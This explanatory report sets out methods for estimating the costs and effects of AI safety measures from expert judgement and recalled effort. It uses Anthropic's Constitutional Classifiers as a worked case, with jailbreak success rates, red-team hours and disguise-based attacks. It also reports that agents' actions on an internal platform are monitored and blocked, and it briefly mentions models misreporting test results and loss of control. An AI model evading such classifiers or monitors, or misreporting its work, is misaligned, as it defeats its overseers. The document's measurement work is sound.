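# Estimating the costs and effects of AI safety measures from expert judgement and memory when records are unpublished

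## What is missing, and what experts and memory can supply

AI companies, research groups and governments carry out many safety interventions, which are measures to reduce the harm that AI systems might do. For example, a company trains a misuse classifier, a small model that screens users' requests and blocks those that ask for help with a weapon. An institute spends a month testing a new system before its release, or a legislature passes a reporting rule. Anyone deciding whether to fund, copy or legally require an intervention would like to know what it costs and how much harm it prevents.

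Published figures on the costs and effects of AI safety measures are scarce. Analysts therefore ask the people who did the work what it required, and ask subject experts what it probably achieves. Nuclear engineers and health economists have worked this way for decades, and most of the methods come from them.

### Why the costs are unknown

The largest expense of a leading AI company is compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run its models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives its computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of that year as $8.95 billion. The amount spent on safety is much harder to find, because the company runs its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than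 by individual workload". The economist Gan (2026) quotes this line from the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* as evidence that labs do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

Anthropic has disclosed more than most labs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures for the public to track, including how a lab divides its compute. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that, in one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. Gan notes that these figures rely on best-effort labels.

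Multiplying 6% by $8.95 billion gives $537 million, but this is not a reliable estimate of spending on safety compute for the half-year. The 6% is a share of research compute, while a good part of the $8.95 billion went on serving customers, so the calculation overstates the spending. Anthropic also counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, which pushes the estimate down. The 6% comes from a sample week in July, after the half-year had ended.

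Headcounts are even less well documented. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist asked the big labs how many people they employ on safety, got no numbers, and turned to the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Three of the four companies said the count was too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. That claim is convenient for the company but probably true, and it makes safety work hard to count. When an engineer spends a morning training a model not to misreport its test results, someone has to decide whether to record that time as safety work or product work.

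Other outsiders have worked from public material. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides the spending of three AI companies into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate out staff spending either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calculates the share of the labs' publications that concerns safety, but its author concedes that this may have little to do with the quantity people care about. Asking companies directly works only for some of them. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed nine companies for its safety index, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

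In a small research group, six people might work on whatever is most urgent without filling in timesheets. A year later, their memories may be the only record of how much work an evaluation took.

### Why the effects are unknown

Some results exist but stay private. A company that measures how often attackers get past its classifier has commercial reasons not to publish the number, and a security reason too, because a good description of the failures would help the next attacker. The gaps in public information follow this pattern. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The index's compilers found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 entries, and these gaps are concentrated in safety and in how the agents interact with their surroundings.

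The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The increase does not show that safety measures worked less well, because wider use of AI and more diligent reporting would also raise the count. The database also leaves out the occasions on which nothing went wrong, so it cannot be used alone to calculate how often AI use leads to harm. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that reviews what companies disclose, concludes that the public does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. For the gravest harms, such as a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that an AI system helped to design, there is no series of past events to count.

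Even a complete record of incidents would not be enough to calculate the effect of an intervention, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the *counterfactual*). If a company had four serious misuse cases last year with its classifier running, and would have had ten without it, the classifier prevented six. The company can count the four cases from its records, but it has to estimate the ten.

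It is getting harder to estimate what would have happened without AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, raises the concern that attacks made without AI will become hard to find as attackers adopt it for everything, leaving no baseline for comparison. Vulnerability databases are little help because they typically don't record whether AI played a part. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, can show that a capability exists, but they are a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow.

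### Recalling and judging

People can fill these gaps by recalling past facts or by estimating quantities that nobody has observed. These tasks are easy to confuse because the same person may do both in a single interview. Suppose a company built a misuse classifier last year. An interviewer might ask an employee how many weeks the team spent on it, which has a true answer even if nobody wrote it down. The interviewer might also ask how much the classifier lowers the chance of a successful attack, which nobody has observed.

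An answer to the question about weeks is a *recollection-based estimate*, a figure for past time, money or results that someone gives from memory. For example, the team lead says "three of us, about eight weeks", and the analyst writes down 24 person-weeks. People forget small scattered jobs, like review meetings and repairs after launch. They also misremember when the work started and ended, round to whole months, and fill gaps with what such a project usually takes. The analyst can look for something to jog or contradict the memory, such as a calendar or the dated history of the code, but asking more people who were not there would not help.

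Asking ten more people might add a great deal to the answer about attacks. *Structured expert elicitation* is a written procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from several experts. For example, eight security researchers receive the same one-page description of the classifier and the same definition of an attack. Each separately writes down how many of 100 serious attempts the classifier would stop, with a range and reasons.

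Experts usually express the range in *quantiles*, which are values below which they put a stated share of the probability. A researcher who gives 20 as the 5% quantile and 70 as the 95% quantile thinks the classifier has a 5% chance of stopping fewer than 20 attempts and a 5% chance of stopping more than 70. The range from 20 to 70 is a 90% interval.

Whether such intervals can be trusted depends on the researcher's *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the intervals are right. If the researcher gives 90% intervals for 50 quantities whose values later become known, about 45 of the intervals should contain the true value. If only 25 do, the researcher is overconfident and the intervals are too narrow.

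*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) lists errors that an elicitation should guard against, starting with overconfidence and including neglect of base rates, meaning how common something is in general. A subtler error on the list is reporting variability instead of uncertainty. For example, an experienced tester who is asked how long a safety test takes on average may answer "between 5 and 40 days" because she has seen jobs as short and as long as that. But after dozens of jobs, she may well know that the average lies between 14 and 18 days. The wider range describes how much individual jobs vary, so an analyst who uses it in a model as the uncertainty about the average will badly overstate how much is unknown.

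Counterfactual questions about the past cause the worst confusion, because they require judgement but look like questions about memory. An employee asked "How many attacks did the classifier prevent last year?" may remember that it blocked about 4,000 requests, but has to judge how many of those would have led to an attack. Similarly, the answer to "How much extra did it cost you?" depends on what the three engineers would have built instead.

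It is sensible to ask for the remembered and judged parts of an estimate separately. Bojke and colleagues compared 16 guidelines on elicitation and found little agreement, but all of them recommend breaking a quantity down into smaller, more observable ones. Asking separately also helps keep the two kinds of number apart in a spreadsheet, where they can look equally reliable. A remembered figure for a finished project is probably not wrong by a factor of ten, but a judged probability of a rare attack easily could be.

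### A short history of elicitation

In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, asked seven experts to estimate how many atomic bombs Soviet planners would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. No one could look this number up. Their procedure, in which questionnaires and replies go back and forth over several rounds, became known as Delphi. Forecasters in business and government adopted it after RAND made it public in the 1960s.

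Nuclear safety analysts used such numbers in larger calculations. Jackson and colleagues trace quantified risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities through a logical tree. Some trees worked back from the accident to its possible causes, while others followed a first fault, such as a loss of coolant, through the success or failure of each safety system. The analysts could use a component's failure record if it had one, but otherwise someone had to estimate the probability by judgement. By 1990, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished a study of severe accidents at five plants, it was convening panels of experts under a formal procedure to estimate the most uncertain quantities.

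The reactor method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think it would therefore need a lot of adaptation to suit general-purpose AI.

Health systems use numbers elicited from experts when deciding whether to pay for a treatment. The evidence for these decisions, known as health technology assessments, is often incomplete. For example, a regulator may license a cancer drug because it delays tumour growth, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The analyst still needs a survival figure for the economic model, so they ask oncologists. According to Bojke and colleagues, 23 of 25 company submissions in one review at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which makes these assessments in England, relied on expert judgement.

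Structured elicitation, in which experts give their judgements under a proper procedure, is much rarer. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, searched the literature up to April 2017 and found 21 studies that had used it, with panels of 2 to 23 experts. Many of the researchers admitted that they had little basis for choosing one method over another. Three years later, Bojke and colleagues looked for such a basis and found hardly any experimental evidence. People who bring elicitation to AI safety, including the companies that now survey their own staff for risk reports, are therefore adopting a practice that has been used for a long time with little testing.

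### When to ask experts, and when not to

When data exist, an analyst should use them instead of asking a panel of experts. A company can get the cost of running a classifier from its computing bills, and its staff can check a sample of requests to see how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Some missing data are also worth collecting. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the only reliable way to learn how much AI helps an attacker may be to recruit participants and test them.

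Expert elicitation is useful when evidence is absent, or when the evidence comes from a different setting and someone has to extrapolate from it to the setting of interest. Even then, it should only fill gaps in the analysis. In all 21 health studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed, experts supplied only a few of the quantities in the model, and in three of the studies the researchers then combined these judgements with existing evidence.

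Expert judgement fails when nobody has relevant experience. Jackson and colleagues write that experts struggle to give informed judgements without any prior data to calibrate on. Experiments by Bojke and colleagues are more encouraging. Participants watched simulated patients respond to treatments, then estimated results for groups with a different success rate, and extrapolating in this way did not seem to make their judgements more biased. But those participants had seen data, and the new groups differed from the old in a known respect. A security researcher who has handled hundreds of break-ins is in roughly that position when judging an AI-assisted one, but nobody has comparable experience to draw on when judging an AI system that permanently escapes human control.

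People estimate the probability of such events anyway, and their estimates are useful. Gan, whose paper asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models, needed to know how much safety research reduces the risk of losing control of AI, which no one has measured. Gan used two judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and 40% under a more cautious regime. Gan interpreted the cautious regime as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research in the model to the value that makes the two figures consistent. In the model, taking the extra compute from customers at the best time lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

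Gan presents these figures only as what the judgements imply, not as estimates. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the same policy gives 14%, and the answer about who should give up compute stays the same. In one version of the model, though, that answer reverses if safety research is less than about a seventh as productive as Gan assumed. Even when a judgement has no experience behind it, researchers can at least use it to find which unmeasured number the decision depends on.

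## Defining the costs and outcomes, and finding the records that do exist

Before asking anyone what a safety measure cost, it is better to write down exactly what the estimate covers and to look for records. An engineer asked "What did the classifier cost?" has to guess what to include. One may count only the weeks spent training it, while a colleague adds the failed first version and the chips it runs on today. Even if both remember the project perfectly, one answer could be several times the other, and the analyst would mistake the difference for bad memory.

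### Drawing the boundary

Anthropic's misuse classifier is the best-documented example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system that guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's answer as it is generated. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

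The analyst has to decide which costs to count as part of a safety measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the main classifier of their newer version by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic already sold. Anthropic would have paid to develop Haiku anyway, so the classifier's cost includes the further training but not Haiku's development.

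The total also depends on whose costs are counted, a choice that health economists call the perspective. The company pays for staff and chips, while users wait longer and have harmless requests refused. Outside groups also spend time on testing. Cunningham and colleagues thank government institutes in Britain and the United States, and the research group FAR.AI, for attacking versions of their system. Anthropic can leave those hours out when it decides whether to run the classifier, but a legislature that wants every company to run one should include them, because someone would have to do that testing for each company.

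Some costs come once and others continue for as long as the safeguard runs. Over a period of *T* months, the total is

cost = one-off cost + *T* × monthly running cost.

A cost figure means little unless it states the period it covers, because development makes up most of the cost over three months, while computing may make up most of it over three years. Engineers can also trade one cost for the other. For example, the newer Anthropic system took more research to design but is far cheaper to run.

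Finally, the estimate needs a baseline. Anthropic's newer classifier system adds about 1% to computing costs compared with using no classifier, but it saves money compared with the old classifier. If someone asks for "the extra cost" without naming a baseline, either answer could be correct.

With these choices made, the analyst can replace "What did the classifier cost?" with something an engineer can answer:

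> Between 1 March and 30 June 2025, how many hours did company employees spend designing, training and testing the misuse classifier? Include review meetings and versions that failed. Exclude the logging system, which the company would have built anyway, and outside testers. Give your median and your 5% and 95% quantiles.

This question covers one cost, for one payer, in one period. Computing and delay need separate questions. The unit needs to be defined just as carefully, because how much faster a tool makes someone is different from how much more valuable it makes their work.

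### Six costs and the records they leave

| Cost | Who bears it | Unit | Record that might exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Company, outside testers | Hours | Timesheets, calendars, code history |
| Computing | Company | Chip-hours | Job logs, cloud bills |
| Delay to release | Company, users | Days | Planned and actual release dates |
| Slower responses | Users | Seconds per answer | Server timings with the safeguard on and off |
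| Wrongly refused requests | Users, company | Refusals per million harmless requests | Log of blocked requests, with a sample checked by hand |
| Lost capability | Users | Points on a test | Benchmark scores with and without the safeguard |

Staff time is usually the worst recorded of the six. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and a note at the end lists who worked on what. For example, three people were the core developers of one component, and 14 built infrastructure. An analyst can use the list to decide whom to interview, but it doesn't include how long anyone worked. If each author spent between one month and a year on the project, the total is between 29 and 348 person-months.

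The hours worked by the project's red-teamers, who attacked the system to find its weaknesses, are better documented. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, roughly one person's working year, from computer logs of when requests arrived, counted in five-minute blocks. For an earlier system, they give an average of 27 hours to discover a serious jailbreak, based on the red-teamers' own reports. The logs probably miss time spent thinking between requests, and the reports may be too high or too low. Where both exist for the same people, an analyst can check one against the other.

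A delay is on record only if someone wrote down the original plan. The Indian Express, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. To attribute that delay to the security work, an analyst would need to know whether training would otherwise have started on time, or whether something else, such as late chips, would have delayed it anyway. Gan instead estimates delay with a model, in which the period of rapid AI development ends 0.11 months (about three days) later for every percentage point of a lab's computing moved from capability research to safety. That figure depends on an assumed relation between computing and the pace of research, so it can stand in for a missing record but is not a measurement of an actual delay.

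Refusals are easier to count than to interpret. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 0.05% as the new system's refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the underlying paper, Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the share of all real requests that the system refused. Some of those requests presumably deserved refusal, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals. The average also hides differences between users. In tests, the new system's low-compute first stage flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did, so a biology student will probably meet far more refusals than someone planning a holiday. An analyst who counts the student's refused question as a wrongful refusal should not count it again as lost capability.

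### From blocked attacks to prevented harm

Developers can measure how often attacks get past a safeguard, but a funder wants to know how much less likely an incident has become, which nobody can measure. The definition of the outcome should name both quantities and the steps that connect them.

Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the first Constitutional Classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. These are rates per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each attacker made 50 attempts, each with an independent 4.4% chance of success, about 89% of attackers would succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that catches a trick once will usually catch it again, but the example shows why we have to specify in the question whether we mean attempts or attackers.

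Anthropic's researchers concentrate on jailbreaks that work across many questions. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a single attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each meeting at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. Language models wrote the criteria and graded the answers. The count depends on a judgement about how much detail is dangerous, since half the detail might be enough for one weapon and useless for another.

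An attack that gets past the classifier may also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Its score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other.

A simple way to connect the measured result with the harm is

incidents prevented per year = *A* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) × *h*,

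where *A* is the number of serious attackers per year, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the shares of them who get useful help without and with the classifier, and *h* is the extra chance of an incident that such help gives an attacker who can also consult everything else, including other companies' models. Suppose there are 20 attackers, the classifier cuts the share who get help from 90% to 30%, and *h* is one in a thousand. The classifier then prevents 0.012 incidents per year, or about one in 83 years. Red-teaming provides evidence about *s*₀ and *s*₁, and the company's logs provide some about *A*. The value of *h* comes almost entirely from judgement, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer.

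Counts of blocked actions are one of the first inputs to this calculation. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic screens every action AI agents take on its main internal platform. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. Many of these may have been harmless slips or repeat attempts by the same agent. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If those reviewers recorded which cases would have caused damage, that record would be much more useful than the number of blocks. Multiplying their weekly caseload by the time they remember spending on each case would give part of the staff cost.

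### What Anthropic has published about its classifiers

The first system added 23.7% to the cost of computing and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests. These figures are for an updated version of the system. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explains that the most heavily tested version was an earlier prototype, which people spent thousands of hours attacking. The prototype refused too much and used a lot of computing. The updated version showed similar resistance, but on artificially generated tests. Dividing the updated version's cost by the prototype's effect would combine figures from two different systems.

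Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems. The "last generation" has separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer. The "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to spot. In the "two-stage" system, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes about 10% of it to a better one. The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity that the main model already produces.

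| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the old classifier's cost, not the new system's overhead. That overhead is 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's statement that the new system adds roughly 1%. The 1% estimate applies to Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

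The fall in refusals depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% figure from 2025. In the 2026 comparison, the last-generation system refuses only 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Developers choose a classifier's blocking threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues tuned their version of the old system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. This probably explains much of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. The smaller drop is the fairer estimate of what the redesign achieved.

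Newer models account for part of the saving too. The two-stage system costs 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but updating the better classifier alone reduced the cost threefold, so a company that copied the two-stage design with older models would save less.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than the table suggests. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Red-teamers also found four attacks that got the old system to answer all eight questions and none that did so with the final one, which strengthens the evidence. Still, an analyst should enter the cost reduction as nearly certain and the gain in protection as probable, with a wide range.

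### How far company-wide figures go

Most other safety interventions have no such paper, so analysts use figures for whole companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws partly on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing policies, six about safety testing by outsiders before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The index's 37 indicators also cover practices, such as rewards for people who report weaknesses and trials of how much a model helps human participants. These show which companies run an intervention, which helps an analyst choose whom to interview, but they don't show how much money or time it takes. The index's letter grades don't measure outcomes either. Seven reviewers assign them, each choosing how to weigh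 the evidence, and a C+ can't be converted into a number of incidents prevented.

Estimating the share of staff who work on safety requires a reliable total headcount as well as a reliable count of safety staff. The firm Glass.ai counted 373 safety workers among the 11,000 employees it found at four labs, or about 3.4%. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. That is nearly half of Glass.ai's total for the four labs, so the total was probably too low or soon out of date. Multiplying 3.4% by a current headcount would combine figures from different dates and counting methods.

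Computing figures can improve on the $537 million estimate, which applied Anthropic's 6% safety share to its whole computing bill for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the bill went on training, research and internal use, and 6% of that is $356 million. This figure still depends on a single sample week. Anthropic cautions that computing is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on people.

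The classifier's running cost is a separate item. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the same half-year. If a 1% overhead applied to all of that spending, the classifier would cost about $24 million, compared with more than $560 million at the old overhead of 23.7%. The true cost could easily be half or double the $24 million estimate, because the 1% figure holds for one model and not every model needs the same safeguard. An estimate this rough is often precise enough for deciding whether another company could afford a classifier.

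Gan's model of how a lab divides its computing starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan labels the 5% as an assumption. Anthropic's 6%, given beside it for comparison, is a share of research computing, while Gan's 5% is a share of all computing. About two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill went on research and internal use, and 6% of that is about 4% of the whole, so the assumption looks reasonable for this company. Gan's conclusion would change if the safety share were 18%. Extra computing for safety should then come from capability research, even in the case where the baseline model would take it from customers.

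A proper record of computing would not be hard to design. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log every job with its chip-hours, its owner and, where relevant, the model it ran, and publish the totals about every two weeks. Outside auditors would check them, and the evaluators who already have access to some labs' internal data might suit this role. The sample disclosure gives 4% of computing to safeguard classifiers, a number Dean and Larsen made up to show the format. They count work as capability research if it advances capabilities at all, whereas Anthropic did so when work served safety and capability equally, so the same lab would report a smaller safety share under their rule. Even a complete log would leave out the hours people spent in meetings, reading transcripts and repairing things after launch.

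## Reconstructing past costs from memory

When nobody kept timesheets, an analyst has to estimate the cost of a safety project from what the team remembers. Most team members can say who worked on a classifier, in which months, and roughly how much of their time it took, even though few can say what it cost.

### From activities to a total

The analyst starts by listing activities. For a misuse classifier, the team may have written rules on forbidden content, generated training examples, trained a version that failed, trained another, attacked it and repaired it after launch. People are less likely to forget the failed version if they list the activities before estimating any numbers. The analyst then records who worked on each activity and when, and asks each person what share of their working time it took. Multiplying each person's share by their pay over that period gives the staff cost,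 and multiplying chip-hours by the price per chip-hour gives the computing cost.

Health researchers also use memory to cost new programmes. The *Protocol for economic evaluation alongside the IMPLEMENT cluster randomised controlled trial* sets out how to cost the development of a programme to change medical practice. The project manager and officers describe how they developed the programme and recall each person's work on it as a share of a full-time salary. The hours spent in focus groups and advisory meetings come from administrative records.

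The protocol counts only development time, not time spent running the trial. AI labs need to make the same distinction, because an engineer who was "half-time on the classifier" may have spent part of that half writing the paper. A protocol for costing cancer treatment, *Cost-effectiveness protocol for treating adult HIV-infected patients with Kaposi sarcoma*, calls for observing staff directly, in part because the percentage of effort they charge to a study also covers data analysis and manuscript writing, which are not part of treating patients.

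Here is an invented example. Six engineers worked on a classifier for four months and remember giving it half their time. Each costs the company $40,000 a month, including benefits and overheads. They also used 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) at $3 each. The total is

6 × 4 × 50% × $40,000 + 20,000 × $3 = $480,000 + $60,000 = $540,000.

The least certain number is the 50%, and the total depends heavily on it:

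| Recalled share | Person-months | Staff cost | Computing cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2 | $288,000 | $60,000 | $348,000 |
| 50% | 12 | $480,000 | $60,000 | $540,000 |
| 70% | 16.8 | $672,000 | $60,000 | $732,000 |

Each percentage point in the share is worth $9,600, so a three-point error changes the estimate about as much as a 50% error in the GPU-hours. The analyst should therefore spend most of the interview on the shares.

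The last step is to check that each engineer's remembered shares of time don't add up to more than 100%. Suppose each engineer also remembers spending 40% of those months on the main product, 25% on hiring and 15% in meetings. With the classifier's 50%, that makes 130%. Overtime can't explain the excess, because these are shares of whatever hours the engineer worked. The analyst should look for overlaps, such as meetings about the classifier that the engineers counted twice. If the analyst can't resolve the excess, dividing every share by 1.3 lowers the classifier's share to 38% and the total cost estimate to about $429,000. That assumes the engineers overstated every share by the same proportion, though people interviewed about the classifier may well overstate its share most.

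The number of GPUs a team had, and how long it had them, also limit how much computing it could have used. Eight GPUs running day and night for four months supply about 23,400 GPU-hours, so a team with only eight could have used 20,000 GPU-hours in that time, but not 30,000.

### Micro-costing and time-driven costing

Health economists call this kind of calculation *micro-costing*. The analyst identifies every resource that went into the work and multiplies each quantity *q* by its unit price *p*:

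cost = *q*₁ × *p*₁ + *q*₂ × *p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ × *p*ₙ.

For work that repeats, such as reviewing flagged conversations, *time-driven activity-based costing* is more convenient. Huebschmann, Trinkley and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic considerations and approaches for measuring staff time as an implementation cost*, compare ways of using it in clinics. The analyst draws a process map, which shows each step and who performs it, and estimates the time each step takes. Two formulas turn the times into money:

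hourly rate = yearly cost of the employee ÷ hours available for work in a year

cost of an activity = hourly rate × hours each time × number of times.

An engineer in the invented example costs $480,000 a year. If 1,600 working hours remain after holidays, illness and training, the rate is $300 an hour. Checking 200 flagged conversations a month at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $15,000. The company can count the flagged conversations from its logs, so only the 15-minute figure depends on memory.

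If the first formula divides by the 2,080 hours in a year of 40-hour weeks, the rate is $231 and the same review work seems to cost 23% less. *Health system costs of rheumatic heart disease care in South Africa* instead divides salaries by productive minutes, which is better for estimating a full cost because the employer also pays for holidays.

Even with the right rate, adding up tasks tends to miss idle time. *Cost of TB services*, a study of tuberculosis care in several countries, compares costs added up from individual tasks with top-down costs, which start from total spending. The top-down figures were generally higher because every country's facilities had some unused capacity. An engineer is paid the same for two hours spent waiting for a training run as for two hours spent writing code, but is less likely to list the waiting as an activity.

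### How people misremember

Health researchers have measured how well people remember routine events by comparing patients' reports with medical and insurance records. *Measuring Resource Utilization*, a systematic review of questionnaires, describes one such comparison that measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 for the number of hospital stays, 0.76 for emergency visits and 0.55 for visits to a doctor's office. People underreported emergency and office visits.

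*Self-report versus electronic medical record recorded healthcare utilisation in older community-dwelling adults* reports a similar pattern in older people, who remember emergencies best and under-report more when events are frequent or the recall period is long. In an AI lab, review meetings and small repairs are the equivalent of office visits, and forgetting them will usually make a cost estimate too low.

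*Telescoping*, or misdating events, can push the estimate up. People often remember a striking event as more recent than it was. An engineer asked about March to June may include an exhausting round of data collection that ended in February. *Health service utilization in IBD* compares patients' recollections of a year of care for inflammatory bowel disease with administrative data. Patients reported too few visits to physicians but too many nights in hospital. Telescoping might explain the extra nights, and patients may also have counted day surgery as an overnight stay.

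High agreement with records can make memory look better than it is. In *Self-Report of Healthcare Utilization among Community-Dwelling Older Persons*, 12-month recall of doctors' home visits matched medical records for 86.1% of people. However, 461 of the 574 people neither reported a home visit nor had one on record, so they had nothing to remember. Similarly, if everyone in a department were asked whether they had worked on a classifier, their answers would closely match the code history, mostly because of people who had never worked on it.

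People find it harder to recall how long work took than whether it happened. *Assessing Physicians' Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App* (Wang and Lin, 2021) compared recalled and logged hours for 18 physicians in Taipei. A phone app used GPS to log their time at work, and interviewers who had not seen the logs then asked them to reconstruct their hours day by day. The physicians recalled an average of 57.3 hours for the previous week, when the app logged 65.6, and 58.6 hours for the week before that, when it logged 65.7. They underestimated their hours by about 12%, although those who worked longest still tended to report the most hours.

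Rounding explains part of the gap. When physicians couldn't remember a day, they tended to give times to the nearest half hour or report their regular hours. All of them said they had started at the scheduled time, though the app recorded them at work a few minutes earlier. The app measured presence rather than work, so it may have counted some breaks. Physicians in Taiwan also have a reason to under-report, because the law limits their hours. An engineer whose employer wants to look careful about safety might instead have a reason to over-report.

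Other workers overstate their hours. In *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time*, McElwee, Cresswell and colleagues (2018) sent observers to time seven stockroom managers at six health facilities in Senegal. The managers also filled in a timesheet at the end of each observed day. The observers recorded an average of 4 hours 26 minutes a day, against 5 hours 40 minutes on the timesheets. Waiting for clients took 36.3% of the observed time but only 5.3% of the reported time. The managers had hardly had time to forget their day, but they probably did not think of waiting as something to report.

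Interviews have the same weakness. McElwee and colleagues describe a study in Tanzania in which health workers, interviewed before a week of observation, underestimated their unproductive time. Researchers at three clinics in Ecuador compared interviews, timesheets and records of patients' movements with continuous observation, and judged observation the most reliable.

Because physicians reported too few hours and stockroom managers too many, an analyst can't correct remembered hours with a standard percentage. The stockroom managers were better at estimating how they divided their productive time than at estimating their hours. On average, the shares they gave to three kinds of task were within about three and a half percentage points of the observed shares. This supports asking people for shares and multiplying them by full pay, which spreads the forgotten waiting time across the activities.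 This method works less well for small tasks. Family planning supplies took only about 7% of the managers' productive time, so reporting three points too many overstated that work by more than 40%.

The effect of hindsight is harder to measure because it can push an estimate in either direction, and without records the analyst can't tell which. Someone who knows that the second version of a classifier worked may remember the work on the first as shorter than it was, which would lower the estimate. A team that is proud of a difficult success may remember it as taking longer than it did.

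### Getting better answers

People remember individual days better when they are asked sooner. The physicians in Wang and Lin's study could not give precise hours for 16.0% of days in the previous week and 38.6% of days in the week before that. Huebschmann and colleagues likewise rate recall over one week as more rigorous than recall over one to three months. The interviews in Taipei took less than ten minutes on average, so a lab could easily interview each engineer every month.

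Analysts usually ask much later than that, but old memories are still somewhat useful. In the study of older people's home visits and hospital admissions, recall matched the records about as well after 12 months as after three or six. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of cognitive behaviour therapy* cites earlier work in which a questionnaire could replace a diary for periods of up to six months, although patients' reports may understate the cost of medication. These studies asked patients about visits and treatments, which are easier to count than hours of engineering.

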